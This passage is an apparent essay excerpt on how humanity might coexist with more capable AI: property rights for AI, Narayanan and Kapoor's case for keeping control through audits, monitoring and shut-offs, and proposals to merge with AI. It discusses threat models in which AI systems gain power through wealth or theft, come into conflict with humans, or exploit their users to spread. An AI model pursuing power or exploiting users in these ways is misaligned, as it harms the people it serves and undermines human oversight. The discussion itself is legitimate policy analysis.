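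The proposal therefore works best while people still produce things that AI systems want. That could be the most dangerous period, when neither side is sure of winning, and avoiding a war then would be very valuable. But granting AI systems property rights has a serious drawback, because humanity would give up some of its present control in return for a better chance of peace. An AI system that can own things may gain power simply by growing rich, whereas one that cannot has to gain it through its owner or by theft.

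### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that people must give up control. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes capability, or what a system can do, from power, or how far it can change the world, and argues that societies can let capability grow while keeping control of power. AI would then resemble electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings and working methods around them.

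Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect a similar delay with AI. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organizations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last is usually slow. Hospitals, banks and power companies change even more slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and they are closely regulated. In the meantime, people can limit what a system has access to, audit it, monitor it and build in automatic shut-offs. None of these precautions requires the system to share human values. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they have done it.

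They also doubt that AI will pull far ahead of people who have AI tools of their own. Grace made a similar point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*. She wrote that an AI agent that made art would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She also noted that money, allies, legal standing and a reputation for honesty all help to win power, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The earnings gap is reasonable evidence about differences between people, but weak evidence about a mind outside the human range.

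Scott Alexander and other writers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025. They argued that AI was already spreading quickly, even among doctors and lawyers, because anyone can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganize. They also expect the fastest progress to come from AI systems doing research inside AI companies, since that research would not have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI.

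The two camps disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint essay at the end of that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the group agreed that if very strong AGI were built and deployed soon, it would not be a normal technology. They disagree mainly about whether that is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore mostly give reasons to doubt that a far more capable successor will appear quickly, and say less about how people could live securely beside one that did.

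Slow adoption also offers less protection than it seems to. The tractor, a normal technology, had reached only 4 percent of American farms by 1920, 23 percent by 1940 and 81 percent by 1969, but it still replaced the working horse. Unlike horses, people can use the time to change the rules, but they may not, since competing companies and governments gain by loosening restrictions first. Restrictions can also fail, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

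This proposal does more than the others to preserve human control. It depends on people continuing to refuse AI systems certain kinds of access, even when granting it would be profitable and the systems have behaved well for years.

### Merging with the successor

Humans might avoid being displaced by merging with their successor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called a merger "probably our best-case scenario", in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about one another. He writes that merging could mean putting electrodes in the brain or simply becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

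A person can be devoted to a chatbot whose developer changes its personality overnight. Such a friendship makes people dependent on AI without giving the two sides a common interest. An implant would connect them more closely, but its maker might still control the software.

Biologists have a stricter standard for when two kinds of organism have become one. In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole. Such a merger happened well over a billion years ago, when one cell took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells. Neither partner's descendants can now manage without the other.

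For selection to act on human-AI pairs, Lewontin's three conditions would have to hold for the pairs themselves, not just for the people or the AI systems in them. The partners' fortunes would also have to be closely linked, so that neither could do well at the other's expense. Little of this is true yet. Children do not inherit their parents' AI systems, and a company can copy the same system for millions of unrelated customers.

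AI generations are much shorter than human ones, which is a serious obstacle to a merger. Suppose one version of an AI exploits its users and so spreads 1 percent faster per AI generation than its rivals. Even at the slowest pace in Lo and Zhao's estimate, 25 AI generations to one human generation, it would gain 28 percent on them by the time the users' children grew up. Selection on human-AI pairs could stop it only if the harm it did to users' families held it back by more than that. A true merger would probably require an AI that passed only from parent to child, and no AI company has much reason to sell such a product.

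Even if people merged completely with machines, either part could end up in control. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own, and the cell's nucleus now holds the genes for more than a thousand proteins that they need. Mitochondria are indispensable and well supplied, but the nucleus controls most of what they do. People could end up in the same position, providing legal standing or a few remaining skills while the machine part makes the decisions.

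If chess is a guide, the human part of a merged mind might be useful only for a time. For some years after computers first beat the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner was as likely to spoil a good move as to find a better one. A law could require the human part of a merged mind to approve every important decision, but such minds would still have to compete with AI systems that didn't have to wait for human approval.
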